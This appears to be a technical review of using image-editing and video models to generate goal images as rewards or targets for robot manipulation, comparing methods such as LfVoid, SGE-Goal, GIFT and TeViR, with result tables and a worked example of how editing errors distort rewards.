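An image-editing model can make a goal image from a text prompt. For example, it can take the robot's current camera image and the sentence "open the microwave" and produce a picture of the same kitchen with the microwave open. In several robot experiments, generated goal images worked nearly as well as real ones when the edit was right, but worse than no goal image at all when it was wrong. None of these experiments used CLIP similarity to the edited image as the reward, and nobody seems to have published that method for manipulation.

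### From a sentence to a target

Let $\hat g$ be the picture that the editor makes from the robot's first camera image $x_0$ and the user's sentence. With delta features, the reward is

$$\phi(x_t)=c\big(E_I(x_t)-E_I(x_0),\;E_I(\hat g)-E_I(x_0)\big).$$

The first camera image appears on both sides, so the user doesn't have to supply a separate picture of the starting state. If the editor changes only the microwave, the rest of the kitchen largely cancels. The edit removes some of the drawbacks of text prompts and goal images, but not all:

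| Drawback | With an edited camera image as the target |
|---|---|
| Somebody has to do the task to get the picture | Removed |
| An internet photograph shows a different kitchen | Removed, if the editor leaves the scene alone |
| CLIP has to match an image with a sentence | Removed from the reward, but the editor has to link the words to the scene |
| The result depends on the wording | Kept |
| A picture shows one outcome out of many acceptable ones | Kept |
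| The arm can hide the object | Kept |

If the text prompt doesn't specify an angle for the door, the image editor still generates a door at a particular angle, and the reward favours that angle whether or not the user cares about it. But the user can look at the image and reject it before the robot starts. The user can't check a text embedding this way, even if a linear map has moved it closer to the image embeddings.

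### LfVoid: edited images in reinforcement learning

*Can Pre-Trained Text-to-Image Models Generate Visual Goals for Reinforcement Learning?* tested this idea in 2023 with a method called LfVoid, short for Learning from the Void. It uses a pretrained diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in steps. To show a dirty table wiped clean, the method proceeds as follows:

1. It fine-tunes the diffusion model on 12 to 20 pictures of the robot's gripper, so that the gripper keeps its appearance in the edit.
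2. It works backwards from the camera image to the noise from which the model would generate that image.
3. It generates the picture again with "nothing" in place of "markings" in the prompt. For the first 40 of 50 steps, it reuses the original picture's attention maps, which control where each word takes effect. This preserves the layout.

These steps can change how an object looks but can't move it. For a cube-pushing task, the user also had to draw a box where the cube should end up, and the method strengthened the effect of the words "red cube" inside that box. The sentence alone was therefore not enough to specify a goal defined by position, and CLIP also has trouble with text prompts for such goals.

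LfVoid generates 1,024 edited goal images per task and trains a classifier to distinguish them from the robot's recent frames. The reward is the classifier's output for the goal class. VICE uses the same approach with real images. LfVoid's reward isn't zero-shot because the classifier has to be trained.

The table compares four sources of reward in simulation. InstructPix2Pix is an existing image editor, and its edits were used in the same classifier training. CLIP's text reward used no classifier, so the comparison doesn't show how CLIP would have scored the edited images.

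| Task | CLIP with text | InstructPix2Pix edits | LfVoid edits | Real goal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe table (stain particles removed, out of 100) | 0.0 | 1.7 | 21.3 | 22.0 |
| Switch light from red to green (success, %) | 10.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 | 93.3 |
| Push cube to target (success, %) | 12.5 | 3.3 | 27.9 | 30.0 |

LfVoid came close to real goal images on two tasks. On the light task, its result has a spread of 50 points, as three perfect runs and one complete failure would give. Even real goal images led to only modest success at wiping and pushing, so the learning method was probably the main limit on those tasks. InstructPix2Pix often changed the colours of the whole image and failed to make the requested change, and its results suggest that a poorly edited goal image is no better than a text prompt.

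The real-robot experiments in LfVoid were limited to scoring five successful recordings per task. The reward from edited images rose almost steadily, much like the reward from real goal images. The editing also required some tuning of prompts and settings for each scene, which makes it less convenient than just writing a sentence.

### SGE-Goal: the right object in the right place

Image editors have improved greatly since 2023. In *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026) asked whether the editors that make the best pictures also make the best goals. They used robot policies already trained to act from a goal image, changed only the source of that image, and did not compute a reward.

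Chatterjee and colleagues' own method, SGE-Goal, splits the edit into three steps. It marks the pixels of the object to be moved, predicts which pixels the object will occupy afterwards, and draws the goal image using both masks. It uses pretrained models for the first step and open image editors, fine-tuned on before-and-after frames from robot recordings, for the other two.

They tested the goals in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot can carry out several tasks in a row. In a chain of tasks, each generated goal becomes the starting picture for the next edit, so mistakes can build up. The table gives success rates (%) for a policy called GR-MG, which received the instruction in every case:

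| Goal image | 1 task | 2 tasks | 3 tasks | 4 tasks | 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGE-Goal | 73.1 | 59.7 | 47.3 | 36.8 | 30.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 63.3 | 36.9 | 18.1 | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| Untuned version of SGE-Goal's editor | 50.3 | 28.6 | 12.8 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| None (text only) | 59.0 | 37.8 | 13.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

With SGE-Goal, adding an image to the text helped at every chain length, and the advantage grew from 14 points for one task to 31 for five. For a single task, the generated image was almost as good as a real one, which gave 73.6 per cent. But images from the untuned editor did worse than no image for one, two and three tasks. For two tasks, images from all six other generators outside SGE-Goal, including Gemini, also did worse than no image.

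Most of SGE-Goal's advantage seems to come from the masks. When Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned the same editor on the same recordings without masks, success on one task was 50.7 per cent, about the same as with the untuned editor.

This comparison shows that adding a good image to a sentence helps, but not that an image alone beats a sentence alone. Chatterjee and colleagues cite an earlier study, *MUTEX*, that tested this with another policy and found 61.6 per cent success with images, 50.1 with text and 59.2 with both. Their own results with a third policy, a version of Octo that they fine-tuned, point the other way. It succeeded in 36.2 per cent of single tasks with a real goal image and no instruction, and in 45.3 per cent with the instruction and the worst of the generated images. This policy evidently relied mostly on the instruction, so the value of a goal image depends a good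 deal on what the policy has learned to use.

To find out what makes a generated goal useful, Chatterjee and colleagues scored the images on 15 qualities and correlated each with the success of the policies. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 or −1 when two rankings match or mirror each other perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated. These are its absolute values:

| Quality of the goal image | GR-MG | GHIL-Glue | Fine-tuned Octo | SIMPLER-Bridge |
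|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the right object | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Shows the right final state | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Looks like a real photograph | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The first three columns show policies tested in CALVIN, and the last shows a separate simulator built to predict results on real robots. How well the image generator followed the instruction predicted success in all four, while photorealism hardly mattered. Qwen Image Edit, which produced the most photorealistic CALVIN images, ranked sixth of nine with GR-MG. Each correlation uses only eight or nine image generators, but a permutation test on the single-task GR-MG results found that a correlation this strong between editing the right object and success would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

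Photorealism may still help an image editor that has to work with real scenes. In SIMPLER-Bridge, Gemini had the highest success rate at 12.5 per cent, ahead of the two versions of SGE-Goal at 10.4 and 8.3 per cent. However, each method had 96 attempts, so Gemini had only two more successes than the second-place method.

### GIFT: the cost of a bad goal image

*GIFT* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) added generated goal images to robot policies that had previously used only camera images and instructions. An image editor generates one goal image at the start of the task, which takes about four seconds. The policy then receives the difference between the features of the goal image and the current camera image. Fang and colleagues retrained only a small part of each policy, for one pass through the data.

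They then kept the retrained policy fixed and varied the quality of the goal images. The table shows averages over the four groups of tasks in LIBERO, another simulated benchmark. The first row shows the original policy, OpenVLA.

| Goal image | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 76.5 |
| Deliberately degraded | 47.0 |
| SuSIE, an earlier goal generator | 47.0 |
| GIFT's fast editor | 77.8 |
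| GIFT's full editor | 81.2 |
| Real goal image | 81.7 |

A good generated goal image raised success by about five points, while a bad one lowered it by almost thirty. A policy that has learned to rely on its goal image can apparently fail because of a bad one even when the instruction is correct.

Subtracting the current image's features from the goal's also helped. On four tasks with a simulated WidowX arm, another policy succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts without a goal image, 57.5 per cent when it received the goal's features directly and 67.7 per cent when it received the difference. Delta features in a CLIP reward are similar, but they subtract the features of the first camera image instead of the current one. This gives some reason to use delta features with generated goals.

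The success rates in these two studies don't carry over to CLIP rewards because, as with *Open-HumanWAM*, the policies had already learned how to act and needed the image mainly to select the goal. When Fang and colleagues added goal images, OpenVLA still never put an apple in a drawer, a skill that a policy trained with a CLIP reward would have to learn from the reward.

Policies can also learn which differences between a goal image and the scene to ignore. Chatterjee and colleagues encouraged this in their Octo policy by randomly changing the colours and cropping of the goal images during training. CLIP has had no such training for the robot's scene, so an unrealistic texture or a shift in colour could affect its reward more than it affected these policies. The evidence about the image editors should carry over better to CLIP rewards, because an image in which the wrong object has moved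 is a bad target for both a policy and a reward.

### How an editing error becomes a reward error

Chatterjee and colleagues show several failures, including one in which SGE-Goal was instructed to put a fork to the left of a pot but predicted a mask that placed the fork on the pot. A reward based on the resulting image would be highest for a robot that made the same mistake.

Whether an editing error misleads the robot depends on whether the robot can reproduce it. Let $\Delta x$ be the change in the robot's view, $w$ the change that a correct edit would show, and $e$ the error that the editor adds to it. The delta score is

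$$c(\Delta x,\,w+e)=\frac{\Delta x\cdot w+\Delta x\cdot e}{\|\Delta x\|\,\|w+e\|}.$$

If the editor makes the whole picture too bright, the robot can't match it, so $\Delta x\cdot e$ should be close to zero. The error then only increases $\|w+e\|$, which lowers every positive score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. If the editor puts the fork in the wrong place, the robot can match the error, and $\Delta x\cdot e$ rewards it for doing so.

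In an invented example, each embedding has four numbers. They represent whether the fork has left its old place, whether it is to the left of the pot, whether it is on the pot, and how bright the picture is. A correct edit changes the embedding by $(1,1,0,0)$. An edit that also makes the picture too bright changes it by $(1,1,0,1)$, and an edit that puts the fork on the pot instead changes it by $(1,0,1,0)$.

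| Robot's outcome (invented) | Correct edit | Too bright | Fork on the pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork to the left of the pot | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Fork held in the air | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Fork on the pot | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

With the last edit, a robot that has placed the fork correctly can raise its reward by picking it up again. This is worse than an uninformative text prompt because the reward consistently leads the robot to the wrong state. The example suggests why photorealism mattered so little to the policies, and why it might matter less to a delta reward than expected. However, brightness and fork position won't be neatly separate in real CLIP embeddings.

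Other editing errors would also mislead the robot. SGE-Goal sometimes redrew the arm but left the object where it was, which would reward the robot for moving only its arm. It also once drew a new block where the moved block had been. When prompted for a picture of the robot picking up a bottle, LfVoid's diffusion model stretched the arm to reach it instead of bending its joints, producing a picture that no robot could match exactly.

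A person would quickly spot most of these errors, so checking a single goal image before training is an easy safeguard. Checking is less practical for a method that needs a thousand goal images, or for a robot that generates a new goal after each task.

### Generated goals scored with an encoder

The simple version of the idea needs only an image editor and CLIP. The recordings from the simulated kitchen would be enough for a first test, which would add the edited first frame as a target alongside the real goal image and the text prompt. *MARVL* is the closest attempt with CLIP. It successfully replaced hand-collected goal images with generated ones, but it fine-tuned CLIP and still used text in its final reward.

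*Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) generates a whole video of the task from a sentence and a starting image. It adds two rewards based on this video to the environment's own reward. The first is the cosine similarity between the video model's encodings of the generated video and of the robot's recent frames. For the second, CLIP picks the frame of the generated video that best matches the sentence, the image encoder DINOv3 turns that frame into an embedding, and a trained network estimates how likely the robot's next action is to lead to the state shown in that frame.

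CLIP chooses the goal image but doesn't score the robot against it. Choosing the image still requires matching images with text, which can go wrong. In a generated video of a robot picking up an apple, CLIP's first choice was a frame in which the gripper hadn't fully grasped the apple, while its second choice showed a successful grasp.

Wang and colleagues also tested videos in which objects jumped from place to place. On a simulated pick-and-place task, the agent earned 454 points with the environment's reward alone, 796 when the generated video was added, and 574 when the video had this flaw. The flaw removed about two thirds of the video's benefit, and it might have done more harm without the environment's reward to correct it.

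In another test, they replaced DINOv3 with SigLIP 2, a CLIP-like encoder trained on images paired with text. The score of a simulated walking robot fell from 782 to 448, below the 640 it earned with the environment's reward alone. The test covered only one task, which involved no manipulation, and the goal embedding went into a trained network, so the result is weak evidence about cosine similarity. Still, a goal image from any source may need an encoder that compares images well.

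*TeViR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the simple version because its reward doesn't use the environment's reward. A video model generates eight frames of the task from a sentence and the first camera images, and the robot's reward depends on the cosine similarity between its current view and these frames. A second component tracks the robot's progress through the sequence so that it can't skip a step such as grasping the doorknob. Using three cameras reduces the problem of the arm hiding the object.

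Chen and colleagues report that rewarding cosine similarity to goal images generated from text raised the average success rate by 49.1 per cent on 11 MetaWorld tasks and by 29.0 per cent on two real-world tasks, with the same amount of training. They compared images using VQ-GAN, an encoder that learns to compress pictures and reconstruct them. To do this, it has to keep details like the position of a window, whether or not a caption would mention them. The result shows that cosine similarity to generated images can work as a reward for manipulation, but not that it would work as well with CLIP's embeddings.
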